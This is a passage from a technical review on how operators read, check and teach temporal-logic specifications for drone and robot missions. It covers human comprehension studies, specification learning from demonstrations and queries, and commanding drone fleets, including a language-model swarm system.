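This gives about 0.18 for the first study and 0.30 for the second. Even these figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second study used different people, a different game and longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols).

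The 2024 study did not clearly reproduce the bias towards approval, as people were not significantly less accurate on invalid specifications than on valid ones. It was smaller and used fewer questions, so it may have missed the bias, but the best evidence for the bias is still a single experiment.

In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew broke the specification. Some were one step too late, and others ignored whole clauses. When the specification was valid, people who drew correct runs were more likely to answer correctly. When it was invalid, the pattern reversed. People who wrongly approved it had often drawn runs that it permitted, while people who rightly rejected it had often drawn a losing run that it did not permit.

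A person can understand a specification well enough to draw three correct runs and still approve it by mistake. Others reject a bad specification for the wrong reason, so the 66% score overstates how well this group understood the specifications.

### One good flight is not enough

A specification is safe to approve only if the operator would accept every run it permits. If P is the set of runs it permits and W is the set of runs the operator would accept, this condition is P ⊆ W. Finding one unacceptable run in P is enough to reject the specification, but finding acceptable runs is not enough to approve it unless they include every run in P.

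Formula M from the cabin mission shows how this misleads people. Suppose the volunteer wants the drone to make one round trip and then stay at home. To simplify the counting, suppose also that at every step the drone is either at a cabin or at home and sees nobody. It may stay in one place for several steps.

| Steps in the flight | Flights that M permits | Single round trips | Other flights |
|---|---|---|---|
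| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 78 | 42 | 36 |
| 6 | 624 | 192 | 432 |

People will probably picture the mission as a four-step flight such as a, b, c, h, because that is the shortest way to do the job. All six flights of that length are fine. A planner that looks for short flights will also produce one of these six, so showing the volunteer its plan won't reveal the problem. Unwanted flights such as a, h, b, c, h appear at five steps, and at six steps they are the majority.

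The choice of examples therefore matters as much as their number. If software picked three of the 624 six-step flights at random, the chance that all three were single round trips would be (192/624)³, or about 3%, so the volunteer would almost certainly see at least one flight they didn't want. Random examples work well here because unwanted flights are common. If only 5% of the permitted flights were unwanted, three random examples would all look fine 86% of the time.

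Even on a four-step flight, M permits 171 combinations of when the drone sees someone and when it sends a report, so the six possible cabin orders give 1,026 runs. In some of these, the drone reports late. In others, it sends a report without having seen anyone, because G(p → F r) requires a report after a sighting but doesn't forbid false alarms.

### Trained readers and the language Z

People who overlook the false alarms are making the well-known error of reading "if" as "if and only if". Psychologists had studied this error in ordinary language long before anyone looked for it in formal specifications. In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested whether training in a formal language prevents such errors (*Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*). They used Z, a language that describes software with sets and logic. Their 120 participants, mostly university staff, all had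 some training in Z and had used it for an average of 4.6 years.

In one of the four experiments, participants saw an "if … then" rule and a fact, and chose one of four conclusions. One rule said that if a nuclear reactor's cooler is above its maximum temperature, the status is not "OK". Knowing that the status is not "OK" doesn't tell us whether the cooler is too hot, because the status could have changed for some other reason. Participants answered such questions correctly 85% of the time on average, but in the hardest version up to 45% drew a false conclusion. When the "if" part was true and they only had to apply the rule, they were right 98% of the time.

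A volunteer who receives a report from the drone faces the same question as the reactor's operator, because G(p → F r) allows the drone to send a report even if it saw no one.

Realistic wording helps only sometimes. In the "if … then" experiment, people who read about reactors and libraries got 90% right, while those who read about colours and shapes got 79%. In the other experiments, people often did better with the abstract version. Giving propositions familiar names such as "at cabin A" may therefore help people read some formulas but mislead them about others.

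Rewriting a rule in an equivalent form looks more promising. Vinter and colleagues give the example of a missile system with the rule "if the missile is not at the target, the report says Miss". A reader who sees a report of "Hit" has to reason backwards to conclude that the missile is at the target. With the equivalent rule "if the report says Hit, the missile is at the target", the reader can draw that conclusion directly. Their statistical model predicted that the change would cut an expert's chance of missing the conclusion from 4.4% to 0.5%, but the model explained only 18% of the variation in people's answers, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The same change is possible in a mission specification. G(¬s → ¬c) and G(c → s) both require a radio signal at cabin C, but the second is easier to use when checking what a visit to C requires.

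In *Formal Specification Comprehension* (2014), Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested 25 students about two months into a course on Z. The students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols and 79% of the time about "if … then" rules, although this fell to 66% when one rule contained another. They concluded that people can understand specifications after modest training, and that Vinter's less hopeful findings do not necessarily hold. Siu and colleagues object that the participants were all still taking a course on the subject and did best when they only had to recognise symbols.

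The students' worst score, 63%, was for operations that a specification describes only in part. In Z, a value that the description doesn't mention may change in any way, whereas in a program it stays the same. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as if they were programs. Operators could easily make the same mistake. M doesn't mention altitude, so it allows the drone to fly at any height, but a volunteer may assume the drone will fly at its usual height.

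Putting the studies side by side suggests why their conclusions differ.

| Study | Readers | What they had to decide | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinter and colleagues, "if … then" rules | Trained users of Z | What follows from one rule and one fact | 79% and 90% |
| Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer | Students on a Z course | What a specification means, often for one given input | 63% to 89% |
| Greenman and colleagues, newcomers | Students after a textbook chapter or lecture | Whether one trace satisfies a formula | 73% and 80% |
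| Siu and colleagues, 2023 | Mostly the general public | Whether every permitted plan wins | 45% |
| Hurley and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly the general public | Whether every permitted plan wins | 62% to 67% |

People scored higher in studies where they had a single case to consider. They also had more training in those studies, and the number of possible answers varied across studies, so the table can't show how much each factor contributed.

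*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) suggests that training isn't essential for the easier task. People without any training in logic asked about the behaviour of a simulated driver through a structured interface, which expressed their questions in LTLf. They were good at forming and interpreting these questions, although some ignored the constraints on what the car did along the way. But they were asking for examples of a behaviour, which a user can check by looking at a few, and not whether the car would always behave well.

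### How far the results apply

Siu's team does not claim to have measured how well people would check a real robot. Participants had learned the game minutes earlier and had one session to get used to it. Even specialists in formal methods had little relevant practice, because they rarely check specifications by hand. A mistake cost participants less than a dollar in the first study and two dollars in the second. A rescue coordinator who knows the hills and has seen searches go wrong might look harder for problems and know where to find them.

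The games were also much easier than a real mission in some ways. The aim could be stated in one sentence, the opponents stood still and nothing unexpected happened. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people can't check a specification against such a simple aim, they will do worse with a complicated one. To help settle the disagreement, researchers could give operators specifications for missions from their own work, some with faults, and count how many faults they find.

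Another objection is that nobody needs to read these specifications unaided. The rules for winning can be written as a formula, so a model checker could have answered every question in both experiments. Hurley and colleagues accept this. They chose winning because it gave every question an objective answer, and they used it as a stand-in for aims that are harder to write as a formula, such as watching out for cyclists.

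This suggests giving software more of the work. If the volunteer can state an expectation, such as "once it's home, it stays home", a program can search for a flight that satisfies M but breaks it. The program would return a, b, c, h, a, and the volunteer would see the problem without reading a formula. But the program can test only the expectations the volunteer thinks to mention, and people leave out what seems obvious to them.

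The disagreement is narrower than it seems. Siu told MIT News that researchers confuse precise meaning with interpretability, but also that the results are no reason to stop using formal specifications to explain what a system will do. The two experiments give good reason to doubt that a person can guarantee a specification is right by reading it once. They don't rule out that people could learn to do this, or that better tools would help.

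### Aids for the person who approves

Some recent work assumes that operators need help. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to explain which part of a requirement each part of a formula came from, and discusses software that draws formulas as timelines. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students interpret LTL formulas with and without explanations from a language model, then used the results to improve the model's instructions. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) lets people who know their field but not temporal logic check the meaning of a complete STL specification and revise the requirement behind it. In its experiments, which include a user study, precise feedback made the result depend much less on the translator's quality.

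People can like an explanation that doesn't make them more accurate, as happened with the indented English in the 2023 study, so ratings are a poor substitute for a test. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how well program specifications helped them understand the code. They rated the specifications the software generated about as highly as the reference ones, but nobody checked whether they had understood either.

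Kevin Leahy, who worked on the 2023 experiment, now has a research group at WPI that aims to find out how people interpret formal languages and how to make those languages easier to interpret. The group does not appear to have published a new experiment with human participants on this question since 2024.

Siu and colleagues suggested showing people several specifications and asking which one is right. Someone who tends to say yes then has to choose, for example, whether the drone should report "at the next step" or "by the end of the flight". The method works only if one of the options is right, and the team did not test it. Some tools already choose flights that satisfy one specification but violate another, so that the operator can compare behaviour instead of formulas.

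Hurley and colleagues propose that software should also look for near-failures, using the robustness measure of STL to find flights that satisfy the specification by the smallest margin. If the drone must stay at least 50 m from the fire, the operator would see a flight that comes within 50.5 m of it and could decide whether that is too close on a windy day. These examples are good at exposing a badly chosen number but are less likely to expose a missing clause. The flight a, h, b, h, c, h doesn't satisfy M by a smaller margin than a, b, c, h does, so a search for small margins isn't especially likely to find it.

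The operator most needs to see examples that the specification allows but its author did not intend, which *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) calls "bad instances". Only a person can recognise them. Examples that the specification narrowly forbids can also help people see the limits of what it allows.

The closest test of this idea is in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited people online, showed them diagrams and asked them to work out the hidden rules. Under one set of rules, a spaceship could dock at a blue station only if it carried a blue transponder, and could not pass more than two stations without docking. Some participants saw only diagrams that obeyed the rules, some saw only diagrams that broke them, and some saw both. Everyone then sorted new diagrams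 and statements into right and wrong.

Diagrams that broke the rules helped in all three sets, although the best way of presenting them varied. Showing several correct diagrams at once made no clear difference. Students whom Dyer and colleagues asked to think aloud used an incorrect example to guess a rule, then checked that no correct example violated it. With a larger set of rules, they often didn't know what to guess, and closely matched pairs of correct and incorrect examples helped. For the cabin mission, such a pair could be a, b, c, h, which M permits, and a, b, h, c, which it forbids.

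These participants never saw the rules and had no intention of their own to compare them with. An operator approving a mission has both, so the benefit may not extend to operators. The evidence is still better than for most of the other aids.

Hurley and colleagues also suggest training people to look for loopholes. They wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who do this for a living, would be better at it than specialists in formal methods. Nobody in their experiment received such training, but one participant did something similar by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A volunteer could check M the same way, by imagining a drone that obeys every clause but otherwise behaves as badly as possible. It would fly home after every cabin, wait until the last step to report an injured person, and raise a few false alarms.

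## Specifying by examples, questions and demonstrations

In the studies so far, people judged single flights more reliably than whole specifications. Some tools therefore never show the operator a formula. The operator judges, demonstrates or chooses between runs, and software works out a formula that fits these responses.

### Four flights for sixteen readings

A distinguishing trace is a run that one formula accepts and another rejects. Whatever the operator says about such a run, at least one of the two formulas must be wrong. Software can use this to find out what the operator means:

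1. Keep a set of candidate formulas.
2. Find a run that some candidates accept and others reject.
3. Ask the operator whether that run would be acceptable.
4. Discard every candidate that disagrees with the answer, and repeat from step 2 until no run separates the candidates that remain.

The cabin instruction can be read in sixteen ways. Suppose the volunteer wants one round trip in any order, an immediate report of any sighting and a 50 m margin around the fire. Except where the table shows otherwise, nobody appears and the drone stays well clear of the burn area.

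| Flight shown | Readings that accept it | Volunteer's answer | Readings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, h | 8 of 16 | Acceptable | 8 |
| c, b, a, h | 4 of 8 | Acceptable | 4 |
| a with p, b, c, h with r | 2 of 4 | Not acceptable, the report is late | 2 |
| a, b, c, h, passing 30 m from the burn area | 1 of 2 | Not acceptable, too close | 1 |

Since k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ candidates, sixteen readings need at least four questions in the worst case. Four are enough only if each question splits the remaining readings in half. Asking first about a flight that visits the cabins in the order C, B, A, reports late and passes 30 m from the fire would be a poor choice, because that flight satisfies only one of the sixteen readings and a "no" would leave fifteen.

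A single wrong answer can lead to the wrong formula. If the volunteer overlooks the late report in the third flight and accepts the flight, the software discards both readings that require an immediate report, including the right one. The resulting formula lets the drone wait until it lands to report an injured person. The mistake causes no contradiction that would reveal it, because every possible set of four answers leads to exactly one reading.

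If the volunteer has a 5% chance of getting each answer wrong, all four answers are right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 97%, but takes up to twelve questions and assumes the mistakes are independent, when someone who missed the late report once may well miss it again. The software could instead lower the probability of a rejected reading without discarding it, so that later answers can bring it back.

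Nobody seems to know how often real operators would misjudge a flight. In surveys by Greenman and colleagues, newcomers to temporal logic misjudged 20% to 27% of traces, but they were comparing the traces with a formula. Operators would be comparing a flight with what they want, which is probably easier.

### Starting from millions of formulas

Real software can't rely on someone to write out the sixteen readings first. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Rajarshi Roy and Xiaowei Huang describe a program that lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size, apart from some obvious duplicates. It first asks for verdicts on ten random runs and takes the smallest formula that fits them as its best guess. It then compares this guess with other candidates one at a time, asking about a short run on which the two formulas disagree. If no such run exists,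 the formulas are equivalent and the program drops the other candidate without asking.

In one example, a service robot must deliver each object it picks up before picking up another. The program's candidate formula is G(pickup → F X deliver), which only requires a delivery at some later step after each pickup. The user rejects the run "pickup, pickup, deliver" because the robot picked up a second object before delivering the first. Since this run satisfies the formula, the user's rejection rules the formula out.

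Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, five times each. When it compared its candidate formula with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 trials. It needed an average of 16.2 verdicts when its queries could use any sequence of events, and 12.5 when they could use only runs possible in a simulated setting such as an office or a taxi. Both figures include the initial runs. A shortcut that considered only three rivals at a time found the target in just 40 of 80 trials in the simulated settings.

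A program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake gave all the verdicts. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong answers to future work. Their target formulas were also small, with at most seven symbols by their count and three different propositions. By the same count, formula M has 26 symbols and seven propositions. In one run, raising the limit to nine symbols produced 31.4 million formulas and took 3.4 GB of memory. The volunteer would probably have to teach the cabin mission one clause at a time, judging each flight by a single rule and ignoring the others.

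The program can also request hints, such as whether something required is missing from a run. When the program used hints to exclude formulas, correct ones reduced the number of verdicts by up to 16%, but incorrect ones cut its success rate to between 54% and 74%, because they could exclude the right formula and lead the program to choose a wrong one. Incorrect hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which formulas to compare first. An interface should probably use an operator's offhand remarks only for that purpose too.

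### One example and a sentence

Starting with ten random runs is tedious for an operator who could say what they want. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) instead starts from one sentence and one demonstration. In its tool, LtlTalk, a simulated robot moves over wet and dry tiles and picks up coloured objects.

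Suppose the user types "take one red item from (7,4)" and steers the robot there to show what this means. That single run fits a huge number of formulas, including one that accepts everything. LtlTalk narrows them down with two assumptions about the user:

- If the first part of the run had been enough, the user would have stopped there. The tool therefore treats every shorter version of the run as a failure.
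- If picking up fewer objects had been enough, the user would have picked up fewer.

For the cabin mission, the demonstration a, b, c, h would give three failures: a; a, b; and a, b, c. The software can infer from the last one that coming home is part of the mission.

LtlTalk then looks for up to five small formulas that fit the examples and share words with the sentence. In the red-item example, the candidates include taking one red item, one item of any colour or every red item. They also include crossing a wet tile first, because the robot happened to do so in the demonstration. To narrow these down, LtlTalk generates new scenes for the user to accept or reject. In the first, the robot takes a green triangle, and the user rejects this. In the second, the robot stays on dry tiles and takes one of two red items. The user accepts this, which leaves only "take one red item".

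Gavran and colleagues wrote ten tasks and ran the tool five times on each. It found the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs, asking an average of 2.4 questions. Without the language input, it found only 9 of 50. The questions mattered too, because the tool's first choice was right in only 15 runs. The five candidates included the intended formula in 38 runs, as many as the tool eventually got right, so the main difficulty was getting that formula among the candidates.

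In one of the failures, the task was to get one item from each of two places, in either order. Any single demonstration has to visit one place first, so the tool inferred that the order mattered, even with a higher limit on formula size. A second example fixed this.

The evaluation describes no human participants. LtlTalk also learns only tasks that the robot can finish, so it can learn "stay dry until you reach (4,1)" but not a permanent ban such as G ¬n.

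### What demonstrations leave open

Some methods ask no questions and learn only from demonstrations. This is hard because good examples can only rule out formulas that are too strict. Every flight that reports at the next step also reports by the end, so no number of good flights can show that a late report is unacceptable. A bad example could show this, but Gavran and colleagues point out that people get confused when asked to show how not to do a task, and nobody in the cabin mission would fly a drone into the fire as a demonstration.

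The software therefore needs a reason to prefer one fitting formula over another. In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, gave each formula a probability. Their formulas combine three kinds of clause: things that must always hold, steps the robot must complete, and the order of steps. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas, the ratio of their likelihoods is

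2^(N₁ − N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of clauses. Each extra clause therefore doubles a formula's likelihood for every demonstration that satisfies it.

For example, if the volunteer demonstrates five flights and visits A before B in all of them, a formula with the clause "A before B" gains a factor of 2⁵ = 32 over the same formula without it. This is sensible if the volunteer chooses at random when the order doesn't matter, because A would then come first all five times with a probability of 1 in 32. But people don't choose at random, and if cabin A is closest to the road, the volunteer may always start there even if the mission doesn't require it.

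Shah and colleagues found this kind of mistake when people showed their system how to set a dinner table. One version of the system inferred from 71 demonstrations that the fork must go down before the spoon. The task had no such rule, but all but four of the demonstrations followed that order. Another version, with different assumptions about how steps depend on each other, found exactly the right formula. An engineer has to choose these assumptions before the demonstrations begin.

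The team reports more than 90% similarity between the inferred and true formulas, measured as the number of clauses the two share divided by the number that appear in either. The true table-setting formula has twelve clauses: one for keeping clear of a centrepiece, eight for placing the objects and three for stacking the plates and bowl in order. Those twelve clauses plus the fork rule score 12/13, or 92%, so a formula with an invented rule can still score above 90%.

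The method assumes that all demonstrations are acceptable, which may be optimistic. In the study by Hurley and colleagues, a third of the runs people drew without feedback broke the specification they were meant to follow. Operators may also not want to give dozens of demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, in *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, say that learning from demonstrations generally takes too much data, and that adding a plain-language description reduces the amount considerably. A language model uses the description to answer questions about example runs that a person would otherwise have to answer.

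### Planning when the formula is uncertain

If several formulas remain plausible, the robot doesn't have to bet everything on one of them. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, plan with the whole list of formulas and their probabilities. Suppose that, after some demonstrations, the software has these beliefs about the cabin mission:

| Possible meaning | Probability |
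|---|---|
| Home after each cabin, any order | 0.40 |
| One round trip, any order | 0.25 |
| Home after each cabin, in the order A, B, C | 0.20 |
| One round trip, in the order A, B, C | 0.10 |
| One round trip, in the order A, B, C, at least 50 m from the fire | 0.05 |

No flight satisfies all five. Shah and colleagues define four criteria for choosing one, and they lead to different flights:

| Criterion | What the planner satisfies | Flight |
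|---|---|---|
| Most likely | The most probable formula | Home after each cabin, any order |
| Maximum coverage | As many formulas as possible, whatever their probability | One round trip in order, 50 m from the fire |
| Minimum regret | The formulas with the largest total probability | Home after each cabin, in order |
| Chance constrained | The same as minimum regret, after dropping unlikely formulas up to a chosen level of risk | Home after each cabin, in order if the risk level is 20%, in any order if it is 40% |

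Minimum regret scores a flight by adding the probabilities of the formulas it satisfies and subtracting the probabilities of those it violates. A flight that visits the cabins in order and returns home after each one scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A flight that visits them in order in one round trip, 50 m from the fire, scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, although it satisfies three of the five formulas.

The team compared three of the criteria on the table-setting task, using 25 candidate formulas inferred from 30 demonstrations. The true formula was the fourth most likely. The eight objects can be placed in 6,720 correct orders.

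| Criterion | Robot runs that broke a rule | Simulated runs that broke a rule | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 8 of 20 | 10,080 of 20,000 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, 30% risk | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20,000 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, 10% risk | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20,000 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20,000 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the stacking rules, so a robot following it often stacked things in the wrong order. The more cautious planners rarely made this mistake, but they used fewer of the correct orders. At 30% risk, the planner considered only three formulas, none of them the true one. It still broke a rule in only 13 runs, presumably because the other formulas included the stacking rule that the most likely one lacked.

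According to MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores*, designers choose the criterion before training, and how cautious they are depends on how serious a failure would be. Caution seems appropriate for a drone near a fire, but it may lengthen the flight and harm the search if the planner keeps to a fixed order that the volunteer never asked for. None of the criteria can ensure that the planner follows a rule that is missing from every candidate.

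### Combining demonstrations with questions

Demonstrations can give the software a starting point, and questions can then settle what the demonstrations leave open. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) presents a method in which the robot learns from a few demonstrations and then performs the run it is least sure about. The teacher says whether the run is acceptable, and the robot updates its probabilities.

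With the beliefs in the example above, the flight a, h, b, h, c, h has a 60% chance of being acceptable, because the two formulas that accept it have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20. The volunteer's answer would therefore be informative, whereas asking about a flight with a 99% chance of being acceptable would usually teach the robot almost nothing. If the volunteer rejects the flight and we fully trust that answer, we can rule out both formulas. Dividing the other three probabilities by their total of 0.40 then gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

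Shah, Wadhwania and Shah also tested this with people, who taught a real robot to set a table. The learned formulas had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true one. A formula with all twelve clauses of the earlier table-setting task and two invented ones would get the same score. The method assumes that the teacher's judgements are always right.

*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) adds a plain-language description and uses STL, so the formulas can contain distances and times. The description suggests what kind of rule the user wants, and the demonstrations and a short dialogue help settle the details.

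Demonstrations alone leave numerical limits uncertain. If the volunteer flies two searches and never comes closer to the fire than 62 m, "always stay at least d metres away" is consistent with both flights for every d up to 62. The true limit could be 60 m or 10 m. Asking whether a flight that passes 40 m from the fire is acceptable would narrow this down more than many further flights at a safe distance.

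### Choosing between two routes

A formula that a flight either satisfies or violates can't express how much each rule matters, but weights can. In their factory study, Wilde and colleagues learned these weights from choices between two routes. In a simple version, each route has the cost

cost = t + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where t is the travel time, vᵢ is how often the route breaks rule i, and wᵢ is the weight of that rule in minutes. If the operator prefers one route to another, the software concludes that its cost is no higher.

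Suppose the volunteer would rather the drone didn't fly over a campsite, but hasn't said how much this matters. The software offers two routes to cabin B:

1. The detour takes 9 minutes and the route over the campsite takes 6. The volunteer chooses the detour, so avoiding the campsite is worth at least 3 minutes.
2. For another trip, the detour takes 12 minutes and the direct route takes 7. The volunteer chooses the direct route, so avoiding the campsite is worth at most 5 minutes.

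After two choices, the weight must be between 3 and 5 minutes, and another pair of routes that differ by 4 minutes would halve this range. With several rules, each choice gives the software less information. If the faster route crosses the campsite and also passes a school, choosing the slower one shows only that the two weights add up to at least the time the faster route would save.

Choices between routes can't establish that a rule is absolute. If the volunteer rejects routes through the burn area that would save 5, 10 or 30 minutes, the software learns only that the penalty for entering it is at least 30 minutes. It may then send the drone through the area to save 40. The operator has to declare absolute rules separately.

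A volunteer can choose between two routes without knowing logic or how to fly a drone. But the software can only offer routes that differ in ways it measures. If it doesn't record noise, it may attribute the volunteer's dislike of a noisy route to some other rule.

### Who answered, and what nobody showed

Few of these methods have faced the people they are meant for.

| Study | What the operator does | Who did this in the tests |
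|---|---|---|
| Roy and Huang, 2026 | Judges runs, may give hints | A program that knew the answer |
| Gavran and colleagues, 2020 | Writes a sentence, gives one example, judges a few runs | No human participants described |
| Shah and colleagues, 2018 | Demonstrates the task many times | People setting a table |
| Shah and colleagues, 2020 | Demonstrates the task, judges the robot's runs | People teaching a real robot |
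| Wilde and colleagues, 2020 | Draws rules, chooses between routes | 31 people, mostly from an engineering faculty |

The tests without people show that the search for a formula works if the answers are right, but not whether a tired volunteer would answer correctly or have the patience for sixteen questions. The factory study comes closest to testing this, since its participants judged routes by their own preferences, but they were not running a real factory.

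Rare events are a problem for all these methods, especially for learning from demonstrations. If a search finds someone in one of every 50 flights, there is an 82% chance that ten demonstrations include no sightings (0.98¹⁰). Without a sighting, the software can't learn that the drone must report people, and it may even learn the opposite. If "never send a report" is among the clauses it considers, all ten flights satisfy it, and the clause gains a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 under the doubling rule of the 2018 method.

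Testing the finished formula on random runs doesn't reliably catch this either. Roy and Huang show that if a formula correctly judges P random runs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such runs is at most ln(20)/P, which is 5% for 60 runs. But if a formula is wrong only when someone appears, and that happens in 2% of flights, it would still pass all 60 tests about 30% of the time. In their simulated settings, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas.

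Distinguishing traces can help because the software can invent a sighting whenever two candidate specifications differ on what should follow. It can easily show the volunteer a sketch in which someone is lying outside cabin B and the drone flies on. An interface could require at least one such question for every event that has a proposition, including a low battery and a change in the wind. It can't generate questions about other events, so the volunteer will have to bring those up.

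## Commanding fleets and changing a mission under way

Questions asked before take-off can't cover everything that may happen in the air. If the wind turns or a drone fails, the operator has to change the mission while it is running. This is harder with ten drones, because an order may have to reach all of them and each may be doing something different when it arrives.

### The Orchestrator challenge

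The US military wants one person to command many machines because its commanders can't spare troops to operate drones one at a time, as Ukrainian units do (Defense One, 2026). On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". This software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by a fleet of vehicles of any make (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group runs the challenge with DIU and the Navy, wants people to give orders in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". The operator should also always understand what the system is doing and why.

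The guidance for bidders includes sample orders, which appear in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. One tells the vehicle to hold position, save its battery and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". In temporal logic, the order is roughly

hold W (threat ∨ order)

where W is the weak "until", since neither a threat nor a new order may ever come. Writing it this way brings out a gap. The vehicle may stop waiting once a threat crosses the line, but nobody has told it what to do then. "Save the battery" has no threshold either, so a planner can't tell how much movement is too much.

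Under the guidance, the software must also work when communication is intermittent, and it may eventually have to run without the cloud. The display must realistically show operators which vehicles they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control".

Bidders had to be ready for testing within ten days of selection. Harder stages would follow over six months, and any company that failed a stage would drop out. On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department will publish the results when the challenge ends, so there are no figures yet on how well operators command a fleet with this software.

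### What a fleet adds to the formula

Suppose the volunteer has two drones for the cabin mission. Each proposition now needs a number, so a₁ means that drone 1 is at cabin A and h₂ that drone 2 is at home. The ban on the burn area applies to both drones, G(¬n₁ ∧ ¬n₂), but either drone may check the cabin. Two formulas for "check A and come back" look much alike:

- F(a₁ ∧ F h₁) ∨ F(a₂ ∧ F h₂)
- F((a₁ ∨ a₂) ∧ F(h₁ ∨ h₂))

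The first requires the drone that checks the cabin to return home, whereas the second is satisfied even if drone 1 crashes at cabin A while drone 2 is at home. With one drone the two would mean the same thing, so a volunteer who has only flown one could easily miss the difference.

Commanding a fleet also requires deciding which robot does each job. Two drones can divide three cabins between them in 2³ = 8 ways, which a person could check by hand. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 15 small jobs and five robots. If each job needs one robot, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, ways to assign the jobs, even before considering their order. A commercial solver needed more than ten minutes for problems of this size.

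Drones may also have to wait for each other. If cabin C lies behind a ridge, drone 1 may go there only while drone 2 hovers over the ridge to relay its signal. If two drones must finish mapping the smoke before two others start searching, the first searcher must start no earlier than the last mapper finishes. Chen and colleagues print this rule the wrong way round, requiring only that the last searcher start no earlier than the first mapper finishes. If the mappers finish at minutes 4 and 9 and the searchers start at minutes 1 and 5, these times satisfy the printed rule because 5 is later than 4, although both searchers set off before the mapping was done.

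New orders raise a different problem, because a formula describes a trace from its first step. Suppose the drone has checked A and B when the volunteer decides to add a footbridge (f). The volunteer can join F(f ∧ F h) to the rest of the mission. But if the volunteer restates the whole mission as "check A, B, C and the footbridge", a new trace starts and the drone will go back to A and B. A new prohibition can also fail immediately. If the volunteer says "stay west of the river" when the drone is already east of it (e), G ¬e is violated at the first step and no plan exists. The formula e U G ¬e lets the drone cross back once and then requires it to stay west of the river.

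An order also takes effect only when the drone receives it. If the volunteer cancels cabin C while drone 2 is out of contact, drone 2 continues the old mission, and drone 1 may plan around the new one. The original specification should therefore state what a drone does when it loses the signal (s). One option is G(G[0,300] ¬s → F[0,900] h), which requires a drone that has no signal for five minutes to be home (h) within fifteen minutes of losing it.

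### Temporal logic and a language model in one swarm

Chen and colleagues built a system for emergencies in a chemical plant, where robots find fires, leaks and casualties as they go. It divides the work between formal methods and a language model:

1. Cameras and recognition software label what the robots see as either a task, such as a fire, or a resource, such as a water tank.
2. A formula in LTL states which tasks the swarm must do and in what order. Software turns it into an automaton and assigns tasks to groups of robots, keeping only assignments the automaton allows.
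3. A language model breaks each task into smaller jobs. It first retrieves the most similar case from a library of emergency plans, then analyses it, drafts the dependencies between jobs and writes out the sequence. It usually offers alternatives, such as shutting a valve or spraying water on a gas fire.
4. A solver picks one alternative and gives each job to a robot that can do it. It repeats this every few jobs, as robots finish or find new resources.

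The operator can check the output of nearly every step. In one case the software mistook a bottle of disinfectant for a fire extinguisher, and the operator's correction made it possible to treat a casualty. In another it classed green smoke as a resource, and an expert relabelled it as a toxic gas fire. Operators can also talk to the language model about its plans, drag jobs from one robot to another, draw areas to explore and steer a robot directly.

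When something changes, only the affected steps run again. A newly found casualty is assigned to a group with the right robots, while a new kind of task needs a new formula. Each mission has its own automaton, so adding a mission doesn't affect the progress of the others.

The operator doesn't write or check the formula, though. Specialists on the team wrote it by hand from written emergency plans, and it has the form

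nominal mission ∧ G(event → F response) ∧ …

with one clause for each kind of event, like the volunteer's rule about reporting people. Even specialists can slip here. Under an "always", the full formula for the plant contains the clause

(trapped ∨ poisoned) U (rescue ∧ monitor)

which is presumably meant to put casualties first. Because this is the strong "until", at every step someone must be trapped or poisoned, or the robots must be carrying out a monitored rescue. A plant that has a fire but no casualties therefore violates it. The clause doesn't mention fires either, so it can't delay firefighting until the casualties are safe. The task order that Chen and colleagues derive does put rescues first, so their software may have used a different version.

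In the main simulation, one operator and 40 robots spent 11 minutes on 41 tasks, which the system split into 155 jobs. In a harder comparison with seven other planners, the system completed an average of 96% of tasks, and the best of the others completed 76%. The 26% improvement in the abstract is relative to that 76%, and the absolute difference is 20 percentage points. The system also finished 72.6 tasks per run, compared with 31.3 for the next best, a planner that also combines a language model with an optimiser.

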